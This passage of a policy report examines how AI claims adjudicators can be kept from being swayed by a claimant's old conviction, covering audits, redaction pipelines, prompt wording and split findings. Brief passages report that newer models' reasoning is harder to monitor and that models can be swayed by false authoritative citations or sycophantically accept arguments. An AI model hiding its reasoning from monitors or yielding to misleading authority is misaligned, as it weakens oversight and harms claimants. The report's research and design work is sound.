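| File | Found that he meant to cause the fire | Refused the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version, both tools | 20 | 21 |
| With the conviction, Tool A | 20 | 33 |
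| With the conviction, Tool B | 32 | 33 |

Tool A refuses 13 more claims than its findings about intention can justify, so the conviction is affecting its decisions in some way other than through those findings. Tool B would pass this check because its decisions are consistent with its findings, but the conviction has changed the findings themselves, which only the comparison with the neutral file reveals.

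The neutral file also shows how often a tool contradicts itself for reasons unrelated to character. Models aren't very good at judging responsibility and blame. Yu and colleagues asked 32 models to rate, on a four-level scale, how much responsibility or blame people in short stories deserved. The best overall, Grok 4.3, matched the human label 58% of the time. Telling models to analyse the separate factors first had mixed results. On responsibility, it raised Kimi K2.5's score from 54% to 58% and lowered Gemma 3 27B's from 52% to 47%. The human labels came from two psychologists making moral judgments, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a legal error.

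### Finding and suppressing a trait inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for a trait directly. They run the model on many texts about people who have the trait and many about people who don't, then average the numbers for each group. The difference between the averages is called a direction, and how far a new text's numbers lie along it indicates how strongly the model represents the trait. Researchers can instead train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the trait from the same numbers.

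Finding a trait this way doesn't show that the model used it. A model that has processed the words "convicted of fraud" probably represents the conviction somewhere, even if its decision doesn't depend on it. To test whether a trait influences the answer, researchers change the model's internal representation of it and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues did this with five small open models. In three of them, probes detected whether a character had acted deliberately with close to 90% accuracy. In all five, strengthening the representation of deliberate action in the later-middle layers tended to increase the blame the model assigned, and weakening it tended to reduce the blame.

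Karvonen and Marks used a similar edit to suppress bias in four open models. At every layer, they moved the numbers to the midpoint between the averages for Black and White people, and did the same for gender. This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It worked even when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college affiliation. On a general knowledge test, two of the models each lost less than half a point, while two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

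Neither study tried to suppress an old conviction, which would probably be harder. A hiring tool never needs to use race, but a claims tool may need the conviction to decide whether an application form was truthful. The insurer would then have to suppress it for some questions but not others. The direction for "dishonest person" may also overlap with whatever the model uses to recognise a dishonest story, so suppressing that direction could make the tool worse at detecting fraud.

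Most buyers can't try any of this, because vendors of closed models provide text but not the model's internal numbers. Even the model's full reasoning is hard to get. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. It found precedents for sharing raw reasoning with outside evaluators under agreed terms, but none of the three companies reports comprehensive tests of whether that reasoning is faithful.

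The problem may also be getting worse. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and the other two companies have reported similar difficulties with their newest models. A buyer who wants internal tests has to choose an open-weight model or get the vendor to run them, while the two-by-two check requires only the files and the tool's responses.

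### Judges' reasons have the same weakness

In his April lecture, Posner listed AI's inability to explain its own reasoning reliably among the obstacles to replacing judges. But according to the University of Chicago Law School, he also described a "paradox of the official story", the gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they actually make them. Models learn from the public justifications. The war-crimes experiment suggests that this gap can be wide, since the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy while their decisions differed sharply between the two generals.

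That experiment could detect a difference only between groups of judges. It couldn't identify which judges would have ruled differently for the other general, because nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it afresh. An AI adjudicator can decide the same case afresh many times, so if the policyholder suspects that it denied his claim because of his conviction, the insurer can run his file a hundred times with the conviction and a hundred times with a neutral statement in its place, and compare the results.

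## Removing character information before the decision

Running the policyholder's file two hundred times may reveal that his conviction affected the decision, but only after he has lost his claim. It is better to keep the conviction from the adjudicator. Courts with juries already work this way. The jury leaves the room while the lawyers argue about disputed evidence, and if the judge excludes it, the jurors never learn what it was. A judge sitting without a jury has a harder job, because the same person must hear the evidence, exclude it, and then decide the case as if it didn't exist.

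### Judges who try to forget

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this ability by giving short written cases to American trial judges at five conferences. Some judges read a case without the inadmissible item, and others read the same case with it. In most of the experiments, the judges who read the item had to rule on whether to admit it before deciding the case, and the table counts only those who excluded it.

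| Inadmissible item | Decision | Judges without the item | Judges with the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's $10 million demand in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his own lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Alleged victim's sexual history | Convicted the defendant | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Median damages | $500,000 | $400,000 |
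| Drug offender's disclosure that he had endangered a minor | Gave the 78-month minimum | 12 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Drugs and a gun found in a car search | Found grounds for the search | 24% | 28% |
| Confession obtained after police refused a lawyer | Convicted the defendant | 18% | 21% |

The case involving fraud convictions is the closest match to an insurance claim. A defective machine had ruined a mechanic's arm, and the manufacturer disputed only how much it owed him for pain and suffering. The mechanic had swindled retired people out of their savings, but his latest conviction was 14 years old. Judges who excluded the convictions still tended to award him less, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment can't show why. They may have doubted his account of the pain (reasoning prejudice) or disliked giving money to a swindler (moral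 prejudice).

The judges seemed able to ignore the confession and the result of the search. Wistrich and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that judges may take more care over decisions that an appeal court is likely to review. The experiments were small, and the one about the search had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Both items were also evidence of the crime itself, whereas the three items that reflected on someone's character all seem to have swayed the judges.

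Perhaps some judges could have ignored the inadmissible information but chose not to, because they thought the result would be unjust. Wistrich and colleagues doubt this, partly because a sense of justice can't easily explain why a plaintiff's settlement demand would change his damages. Withholding the information solves the problem either way, since judges can't use what they never received. Wistrich and colleagues recommend giving each case two judges, one to handle settlement talks and disputes about evidence and another to decide the outcome. The main drawback is that both judges have to learn the case.

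### A fresh file for the decision

For an AI adjudicator, that drawback is minor. A language model normally retains nothing between sessions, so an operator can start a new session with a file that omits the conviction. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the model to ignore the conviction. An insurer could build this separation in six steps.

1. A screening model reads the complete file and compares each item of character information with the insurer's list of permitted uses.
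2. For each question in the claim, it admits the item, removes it or replaces it with a narrower statement.
3. It logs every change, with the original words, their place in the file and the reason.
4. The claimant and the insurer's investigator see the log and may object. Someone who will not decide the claim rules on the objections.
5. A separate decision model receives only the admitted record for one question and gives its finding.
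6. The software saves that finding before it releases material for the next question.

The decision model must not have another way to reach the full file. The separation fails if the model can search the claims database, if a memory feature carries notes between sessions, or if someone attaches the log to the admitted record. If the insurer discovers such a mistake, it can correct the file and run the decision again in a new session, whereas a court would need a new jury.

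The screening model should also check whether the parties dispute the point that an item would prove. *Character Assassination* describes a driver who fled the police and left cocaine in the car. When police arrested a suspect almost two years later, his only defence was that they had the wrong man. The court admitted his ten-year-old drug conviction to show "knowledge" and "intent", which he wasn't contesting. In the arson file, the two earlier fires help answer the claim that this one was an accident. If the policyholder dropped that claim and said that a burglar had started the fire, the screening model should remove the earlier fires from the file.

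Capra and Richter prefer a more flexible test, under which a judge admits a defendant's other misdeeds only if their value as evidence outweighs the prejudice they cause. Wistrich and colleagues favour clear rules, because a flexible test encourages lawyers to show the judge damaging material in the hope of getting it admitted. The six-step design largely removes that objection, because the parties can argue at length about the conviction without the decision model receiving any of those arguments.

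### Replacing the details with a bare fact

*Old Chief* is a useful guide to writing replacements. The gun law required only a qualifying conviction, so a bare admission of one could replace the details of the assault. The U.S. Supreme Court said that before deciding whether to admit a disputed item, a judge should compare it with the available substitutes and discount its value as evidence if a substitute proves the point about as well with less risk of prejudice.

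Deleting the name of an offence can also delete information the decision requires. In Old Chief v. United States, the Court considered a version of the judgment with the offence's name removed. It would have shown that a federal court had sentenced Old Chief to more than a year in prison, but not whether his crime was one of the business offences that the gun law exempts, so the jury would have needed a further explanation. Similarly, if an insurer's application form asks only about convictions for dishonesty, "the claimant had a conviction" doesn't establish that he answered falsely. Adding "that this question required him to disclose" establishes this without revealing what he did.

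The Court limited its ruling to proof of a person's legal status. When earlier conduct is part of the story of the crime, prosecutors can usually present it in full. One reason was that vivid evidence helps jurors accept the burden of convicting someone, which doesn't apply to software. Another was that jurors who notice a gap in the evidence may wonder what the court is hiding and blame the side that seems responsible. A language model might also draw conclusions from a gap, so text that replaces removed information should read as a complete statement wherever possible.

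### Deciding liability before penalty

Some material is improper for one question and necessary for another, so the screening model can't simply delete it. Courts deal with this by splitting trials. In American death-penalty cases, the jury decides guilt before it hears evidence about punishment. Federal judges in civil cases may also order separate trials on separate issues to avoid prejudice. If the judge had split the trial in Smith's case against the Baltimore police, the jurors would have decided whether the officers were liable before hearing about her arrests.

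Forensic laboratories can apply the same principle within a single examination. A fingerprint examiner who has already seen the suspect's clean print may find matching features in a smudged one from the crime scene. A procedure called linear sequential unmasking requires the examiner to record what is visible in the smudged print before seeing the suspect's. The examiner must document any later change to that record, so that a reviewer can see what prompted it.

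For the arson file, the decision model would first receive the fire investigator's report and the admitted evidence about the earlier fires, and decide whether someone set this fire deliberately. Another session would then receive the material on whether the policyholder was responsible. The fraud conviction, which the insurer allows to be used only in judging whether his account is true, would go to a session that answers only that question. The software should pass on only the answers, because a summary of the reasons could reveal the conviction to the next session.

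Splitting a case also has a drawback. Plaintiffs' lawyers have long complained that a jury is less inclined to find anyone liable if it hears nothing about their client's injuries. The decision model needs to know the extent of an injury at the liability stage if that helps to show how the accident happened, but information that would only arouse sympathy can be given later.

### What prosecutors found when they hid race

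California has tried a similar design on a large scale. Since January 2025, its prosecutors have had to make an initial charging decision from documents with racial information removed. They then review the complete file, make a final decision and record any difference between the two decisions. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reported that 34 of the state's 58 counties used free software from the Computational Policy Lab, a research group. The software now uses a large language model, which takes a minute or two to redact a case.

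In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version in a large district attorney's office. It replaced names, places, physical descriptions and mentions of race with labels such as "Victim 1", but left phrases like "black jacket" alone. To check what clues remained, they measured how well a guesser could tell reports with a Black suspect from those without one. The percentages below are the chance that the guesser would correctly rank one report of each kind. Random guessing would give 50%.

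| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Alleged offence only | 63% |
| Redacted report and basic case details, human reader | 70% |
| Redacted report and basic case details, computer model | 75% |
| Full file except the suspect's recorded race | 92% |

The developers' page, Harvard Kennedy School's *Blind charging*, describes the redaction as close to the theoretical limit. That description is fair for the human reader, whose score was not significantly better than one based on the offence alone. The computer model found more clues, and an AI adjudicator may be more like the model than like the human reader.

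The effect on decisions was unclear. Prosecutors charged 57% of the suspects whose cases had a blind review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.6 to 1.4. The office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so there was little for the tool to correct. Poggio reports that a study in Yolo County, the first county to build the system into its case software, found no statistically significant racial difference in charging.

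The blind decisions were harsher than the final ones, which was less expected. Prosecutors favoured charging 68% of suspects after reading only the redacted reports, and charged 57% after reading everything. They changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases, dropping 95 proposed charges and adding 49. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that removing personal details may have made the suspects seem less human. Prosecutors may also have expected the missing evidence to be incriminating, or chosen "charge" when unsure to avoid having to justify a harsher final decision. An insurer should therefore check whether screening raises its overall denial rate, even if it narrows the gap between claimants with and without convictions.

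A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence, and Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered one, also titled *Blind Justice*, with about 49,000 planned cases at five sites. It will mainly test whether blind review narrows racial gaps in charging, and will also measure overall charging rates and review times. The registration, last updated in December 2024, lists no results. According to Poggio, prosecutors have told the software's developers that blind review adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case, but this is anecdotal.

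This is only indirect evidence about hiding character. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the initial reviewer still receives the suspect's criminal history, with direct indications of race removed. Redaction also does not correct a tool that is harsh towards everyone. In an experiment with legal memos, Pulvino and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 leaned towards prosecution even when it had no information about the person arrested.

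### How many files still leak

A screening model will miss some items. Suppose it misses 5% of them and a claim file mentions the policyholder's conviction in six places: the police report, the claims history, two handlers' notes, a lawyer's letter and a credit check. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all six is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. About 26% of such files would therefore still contain at least one mention after screening, and a single mention can be enough to reveal the conviction.

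| Items missed | Files with six items that leak at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 2.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.25% | 1.5% |

The screening model's misses probably won't be independent. A model that doesn't recognise "his time away" as a reference to prison may miss the phrase everywhere it appears. In the extreme case, if a model with a 5% miss rate catches either all six mentions in a file or none, only 5% of files will leak character information, but they will leak all six mentions. Running the same model twice may help very little for the same reason. A different second model would reduce the miss rate from 5% to 0.25% if it caught 95% of what the first one missed, but only to 2.5% if it caught half.

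Longer files are harder to redact completely. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues checked 30 police reports that needed 2,994 redactions, about 100 each. Their tool caught 97% of what it should have removed, and 93% of what it removed was correct. (These percentages don't quite fit together. The tool made almost exactly as many redactions as the reports needed, so the two rates should be nearly equal. They may have counted partial matches differently.) If a report has 100 items and the tool independently misses each with a 3% chance, about 95% of such reports would still contain at least one item that should have been removed. Many of these misses might be harmless, such as a street name that gives no clue to race, but a missed reference to a conviction seldom is.

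An average can hide the harm to claimants whose convictions remain visible after screening. Suppose a visible conviction raises the denial rate by eight percentage points, as in the theft audit, and screening leaves it visible in 26% of files. The denial rate for people with convictions then rises by only about two points on average. That is within the three-point tolerance, so a large enough audit could pass the tool, even though claimants whose convictions remained visible would still face the full eight-point increase. The auditor should run the matched files through the screening model as well as the decision model, and report results separately for files in which the conviction remained visible.

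### Clues, proxies and familiar names

Even when character information is removed completely, the label left in its place can reveal it. "Race removed" reveals little, because everyone has a race, but "criminal record removed" reveals that the claimant has a record. Even a neutral label can be a clue. Suppose that 20% of claimants have a record, and that "text removed" appears in 90% of their files and 10% of everyone else's. A claimant with the label in their file then has a 69% chance of having a record. The screening model should rewrite the passage so that no gap remains, or the insurer should put every claim into a standard form with the same headings.

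Other facts in the file can act as proxies for the information removed. A three-year gap in employment may suggest prison, and an unusually high premium may reflect an old fraud marker. If the insurer sends only flagged claims to the AI adjudicator, the adjudicator's instructions shouldn't mention this. The insurer can test for proxies much as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested for race, by training a model to guess from the screened files which claimants have convictions. If the model does much better than chance, the auditor can look for the details that revealed the convictions. Removing every proxy may be impossible, because a detail such as the employment gap might also be evidence of a financial motive.

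Photographs and video are another weak point. Poggio reports that California prosecutors either leave such material for their second review or, if the material is essential, exclude the case from blind charging. The guidelines summarised in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* require offices to keep a list of any classes of cases they exempt, with reasons. An insurer could keep a similar list. It could also have someone describe the burn pattern in a photograph and give the decision model that description instead of the photograph, which might also show empty bottles on a table.

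Screening can also remove evidence that a claimant needs. If 7% of the tool's redactions in the 30 police reports were wrong, each report had about seven mistakes on average. In a claim file, one such mistake could be serious. A screening model that deletes every reference to the policyholder's affair might also delete the woman's statement that he was with her when the fire started. He can use the log to notice this and object, but only if he receives it before the decision and can understand it. The insurer should also have someone check a sample of removals, because many claimants won't know which details could help them.

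Finally, the decision model may recognise a party from its training text. Replacing names with labels will often prevent this, but the facts of a widely reported fire may still identify its owner. The insurer can check by giving the screened file to the decision model in a separate session and asking who the parties are. If the model answers correctly, screening has failed for that claim. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that screening has worked, because the model might still associate the facts with a news story even if it can't name anyone. Changing the date or town would make recognition less likely, but could spoil evidence about the weather or the fire brigade's response. For a well-known claimant, it may be safer to have a person who has never heard of the case decide the claim from the screened file.

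## Instructing the model and dividing the decision into findings

A screening model can't remove character information that the decision model needs. In the arson file, the session on whether the fire was deliberate needs the two earlier fires, but they may also suggest that the policyholder is the sort of man who burns things for money. The session on whether his account is true may need his fraud conviction, which could also suggest that this claim is another fraud. Since the insurer can't exclude this information from these sessions, it has to rely on how it words each question and divides up the decision.

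### Limiting instructions and jurors

A limiting instruction is a direction to use evidence for one purpose and not for another. Under Rule 105 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge who admits evidence for only one purpose must give the jury this instruction if a party asks in time. Lawyers sometimes choose not to ask, because the instruction reminds jurors of what they are supposed to put aside.

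Harrington and Stillwell (2026) point out in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* that judges usually decide whether an instruction will work by imagining a "reasonable juror", often relying on their own intuition. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that an instruction did not protect Bruton enough after jurors had heard a co-defendant's confession that also accused him.

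Experiments give some reason to doubt that such instructions work. Cheung and Lagnado's participants were supposed to consider character only in judging credibility, but it affected how much they wanted to punish the defendant. In experiments published in 1995, college students listened to a recording of a theft trial that included evidence damaging to the defendant. Some heard the judge rule the evidence inadmissible, and others also heard the judge explain the legal reason. The explanation backfired when the evidence was a prior conviction, but not when it was hearsay (a report of what someone said outside court). A follow-up experiment suggested that the students did not consider the two kinds of evidence equally fair to use. People who think a criminal record is obviously relevant may not be persuaded by an explanation of why the law excludes it.

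Those students only had to disregard the conviction. A limiting instruction is harder to follow because it requires using the conviction on one question and disregarding it on the next. Still, the mock juries in the large Australian study based each verdict on the evidence relevant to that count, so people can sometimes keep such uses separate.

We can't use results from jurors to predict how an instruction will affect a model. Harrington and Stillwell asked hundreds of people how incriminating several pieces of evidence were, then had three models answer as jurors with the same demographic profiles. On a ten-point scale, the average error was 2.5 points for GPT-4.1, 2.9 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude consistently underrated the evidence, while Gemini tended to overrate it.

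### Telling a model to disregard something

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) directly tested instructions to ignore information. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also wrote a blind version of each decision that mentioned neither. They measured how far each model's answers were from its answers to the blind version.

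| Instruction | GPT-4.1's distance from its blind answer | Qwen's distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, so an auditor who compared only group averages might have approved them. But they could overcorrect individual decisions. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but favoured women when Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

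The distances are in log-odds, which can exaggerate the practical effect. A change of 3.85 raises a model's chance of answering "yes" from 50% to 98%, but the same change could also raise it from 99% to 99.98%, which would hardly ever alter a decision. Both models are also fairly old, and neither race nor gender had a permitted use in these decisions. The study therefore gives reason to doubt instructions to ignore a conviction, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

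The last row of the table is especially relevant to designers of claims tools. Christian and Mazor gave the models a clean version of the case and told them to consider only that version, but the original was still earlier in the same session. When they instead gave each model an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the clean version, the models mostly adopted that answer, and their decisions were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction.

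Even then, the models sometimes overruled the fresh copy. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. If the insurer already has a blind answer, its software should use it directly rather than ask a model that has read the full file to approve it.

Katz and Zamir's models responded when told to follow the law, but Posner and Saran's prompt about sympathy didn't change GPT-4o's rulings. An insurer therefore has to test its own wording by running the matched case files with and without the instruction. Suppose the instruction lowers denials from 38% to 32% for claimants with convictions, and from 30% to 24% for those without. The gap between the two groups would still be eight points, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise a six-point improvement for people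 with convictions.

### The order of the evidence and early ratings

General advice to be careful or impartial has also worked poorly. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, presented in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 at the end and, in half the set-ups, also after the first part. The human comparison figures come from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

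| Average final rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating part first, no early rating | 3.54 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Incriminating part first, early rating | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Incriminating part last, no early rating | 4.77 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Incriminating part last, early rating | 6.04 | 5.35 | 5.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last, although the evidence was identical. This effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Giving an early rating also raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, and GPT-5.2's mainly when the incriminating part came last. Small differences between these averages are unreliable, because ratings varied greatly between cases and the six cases were not spread perfectly evenly. But the effects remained when Bessis and colleagues accounted for which case was being rated.

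Bessis and colleagues then tried three other prompts, which instructed the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. For GPT-4o, the careful-reasoning prompt reduced the order effect by about a third of a point, and the others made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, the justification prompt increased the order effect by 0.39 points, and both it and the legal-expert prompt increased the influence of the early rating. No prompt they tried removed the order effect from either model, though other wording might work better, and they deliberately didn't ask the models to write out their reasoning.

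In a claims tool, the position of the conviction in the file could therefore matter as well as its presence. The insurer can run each question with the evidence in both orders and send the claim to a person if the answers differ. It should also keep early fraud scores out of later sessions, because many insurers score a claim when it arrives, before the claimant has supplied any documents.

### Asking about the record instead of the person

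A better instruction may be one that never raises the question of character. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 16-3p* (2016) is a good model. Under the previous ruling, staff assessed the "credibility" of what disability claimants said about their symptoms. The new ruling dropped the word, which did not appear in the regulations anyway. Staff must not assess a claimant's "overall character or truthfulness" in the way lawyers do in court. They ask two narrower questions:

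1. Does the person have a medical condition that could reasonably be expected to produce the symptoms?
2. How far do the strength and persistence of the symptoms, judged against the whole record, limit what the person can do?

For example, a man with mild wear in his knee reports extreme pain. The wear could cause pain, so the answer to the first question is yes, even if the pain seems out of proportion. The second question might depend on physical signs. If a woman says that for a year pain has kept her from standing for more than a few minutes, staff would expect some muscle wasting, and its absence counts against her statement. Staff are comparing her statement with a fact, so nobody has to decide whether she is a liar.

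Staff also have to consider innocent explanations. A claimant may have skipped treatment because she couldn't afford it or because the side effects were worse than the pain. The Social Security Administration's procedure for staff, *DI 24501.021 Evaluating Symptoms* (2024), adds that inconsistent statements aren't necessarily a reason to suspect fraud. If staff do suspect it, they follow a separate referral process.

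Character could still influence decisions in other ways. The same instructions let staff consider a claimant's work record, which one reader may treat as evidence of physical capacity and another as evidence of laziness. The new wording is a sensible model for a prompt, but neither document measures whether it changed any decisions.

An insurer might currently ask its tool this about the arson file:

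> You are a veteran fraud investigator. Considering everything in the file, assess the policyholder's credibility and decide whether his story can be believed.

This prompt suggests a suspicious role, asks for a judgment of the man, and invites the model to use the conviction for anything. A version based on the ruling would be longer:

> The policyholder says that he switched the heater off, left home at 7 p.m. and was at a restaurant when the fire started. Take each statement separately. List by number the items in the record that support it and the items that conflict with it. For each conflict, list any innocent explanation that the record supports, such as a mistake about the time. Then answer "consistent with the record", "inconsistent with the record" or "not settled by the record". Do not assess whether he is an honest person.

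The insurer can leave the conviction out of this session. If restaurant receipts and phone data settle where he was, no one needs to know about the fraud. Only a statement the record doesn't settle, perhaps the one about the heater, goes to a second session that includes the conviction. The instruction for that session would be: "You may consider item 14 when deciding how much weight to give his word about the heater. It is not evidence that he wanted a fire." The conviction then affects only a point on which his word is nearly all the evidence, and the insurer can see what difference it made. The instruction's wording is untested, so it should go through the same audit as any other.

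### One finding for each legal question

The Social Security Administration also divides its whole decision into steps. Staff first ask whether the person is already doing substantial paid work, without considering symptoms. They then ask whether the condition is severe and whether it matches one on an official list. Next, they assess what the person can still do, taking symptoms into account, and use that assessment to decide whether the person could do a previous job or a different one. They don't consider symptoms again at the last step, because the assessment already includes them. An insurer can likewise count a conviction only once, so that it doesn't influence three answers.

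The table does this for the arson file. It assumes the usual American rule, under which the policyholder must prove the loss and the insurer must prove that he caused it deliberately.

| Question | Evidence the session receives | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone set the fire deliberately? | Fire investigator's report, wiring inspection, the earlier fires with their reports and a fire rate | Insurer |
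| Is his account true? | His statements, receipts, phone data, witnesses, and the conviction only if needed | Insurer must show it is false |
| Was he responsible? | Access to the house, debts, and the finding on his account | Insurer |
| What does the policy pay? | The policy, repair estimates, list of contents | Policyholder |

Ordinary software can then apply the rule. If someone set the fire deliberately and the policyholder was responsible, the insurer refuses the claim. Otherwise it pays the amount in the last finding. No model reviews the four findings to decide whether the overall result seems right, because moral prejudice could return at that step.

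A finding that he lied about where he spent the evening is only modest evidence that he burned his house, because he may be hiding something else, such as an affair. It can't make up for a lack of evidence that anyone set the fire. If the second session rejected his account only because of the conviction, passing on that finding would come close to using the conviction to prove arson. The insurer could avoid this by passing on only inconsistencies that the first session found without the conviction.

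Separate findings can also produce a wrong result when each is probable but the combination is not. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that someone set the fire, and 70% likely that the policyholder was responsible if someone did. Both findings pass the 50% standard, so the rule refuses the claim. But the probability that the policyholder burned his own house is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The tool should record the probabilities as well as the answers, and the rule should require the combined probability to exceed 50%.

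Courts have a similar device in Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge may ask a jury for a special verdict, a written finding on each disputed fact, and then apply the law to those findings. The judge can instead ask for an ordinary verdict together with answers to written questions. If the answers contradict the verdict, the judge may follow the answers, send the jurors back to reconsider or order a new trial. Either way, an appeal court can see which finding was wrong.

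Special verdicts protect less well against character evidence than separate AI sessions do, because the same jurors answer every question after hearing all the evidence. They can often guess which answer will make the plaintiff lose, and a juror who dislikes him can adjust a finding to produce that result. A separate AI session can answer its question without any information about how the answer affects the outcome. American courts seldom use special verdicts in criminal trials, partly for fear that a series of questions will lead jurors step by step to a conviction.

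This design requires several findings before the end, but they differ from the early ratings that Bessis and colleagues studied. In that study, the model first answered the final question after reading only half the evidence. Here each session answers a different question after receiving all the evidence admitted on it. The danger of early ratings returns if the insurer runs all four questions in one long session, where the first answer stays in view while the model considers the next.

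### How argument brings character back in

After screening and dividing the file, the insurer still has to let both sides argue. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of argument matters. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Suttle and Lillis then gave the facts and one argument from each side to 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. They ran 24,000 trials and assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of argument would favour each advocate half the time.

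On average across the pairings, the more successful advocate won between 58% and about 70% of cases, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, the range was 63% to just over 90%. The lower averages partly reflect chance, because each judge saw each pairing only about 100 times under each set of conditions. With so few trials, the more successful advocate would win about 54% of cases even if the judge ignored the arguments. The effect was still statistically significant for every judge.

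Some of this influence is proper, because good arguments should persuade and these were hard cases. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments that lawyers had used, it did slightly better against a copy of itself without them, which suggests that content mattered. But the AI judges' preferences didn't fully match those of two law graduates, who both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall but didn't rank GPT-4o last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that nobody yet knows whether human judges are easier or harder to sway. If AI judges are easier to sway, a policyholder who writes his own appeal will be at a greater disadvantage against the insurer's lawyers than he is now.

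Reversing the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The 11% figure, from the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be ordinary variation. Without any arguments, that model gave its most common answer in 92% of runs, so two identical runs would disagree roughly 8% to 15% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent without arguments, at 95% to 97%, but changed its answer in 16% to 18% of trials when the order was reversed, which is harder to attribute to chance.

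Models can also differ widely in how they respond when only one side argues. Suttle and Lillis asked models to decide a case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides 11% to 18% of the time when the argument came in a new session, and 55% to 66% of the time when it came as a reply to the model's own decision. GPT-5.1 was less likely to switch when the argument came as a reply than when it came in a new session. An insurer that lets claimants dispute a decision in the original chat could therefore reward persistence if it uses one model and ignore it if it uses another.

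None of these trials varied anyone's character, but they suggest how argument could undo the screening. The insurer's lawyer can write that "a man with his history" shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, which reveals that there is a history. The policyholder's lawyer may describe him as a devoted father who coaches children's football. That puts character before the model without any evidence and invites the other side to reply.

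In Wu's experiment with simulated jurors, praise meant to help a defendant could count against him. For most models, the effect of a courtroom statement on the verdict depended more on how well the defendant's background matched the juror's politics than on the statement's emotional force or remorse. One defendant said that he had run a business for thirty years, paid his taxes and taught his children to respect the law. A juror with opposing politics gave him a heavier verdict after the statement, complaining that he had dwelt on his "privileged status".

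A lawyer could also attack the limiting instruction itself. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) found that legal models tend to trust false information that looks authoritative, and that larger models do so more. A submission citing a convincing but mistaken ruling might therefore persuade the decision model that it may use the conviction to prove arson. The list of permitted uses should be fixed before the decision session, and any dispute about it should go to the person who rules on objections.

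The insurer can send arguments through the screening model along with the evidence, and require each argument to name the question it addresses and the numbered items it relies on. This rule would admit "He owed $30,000, see item 9" but not "a man with his history". The auditor can test how much the quality of advocacy still affects decisions by having a strong model and a weak one argue the policyholder's side of the same files. If the weak model loses many more claims, the insurer could offer to help claimants without lawyers draft their arguments from the admitted record.

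## Human review, disclosure and the right to challenge

Organisations that openly use AI adjudicators usually have a person sign each decision, and they present the signature as the safeguard against the tool's mistakes. The signature establishes who is responsible, but whether it keeps a policyholder's old conviction from influencing the decision depends on what the signer has read and when they read it.

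### Where AI adjudicators are in use

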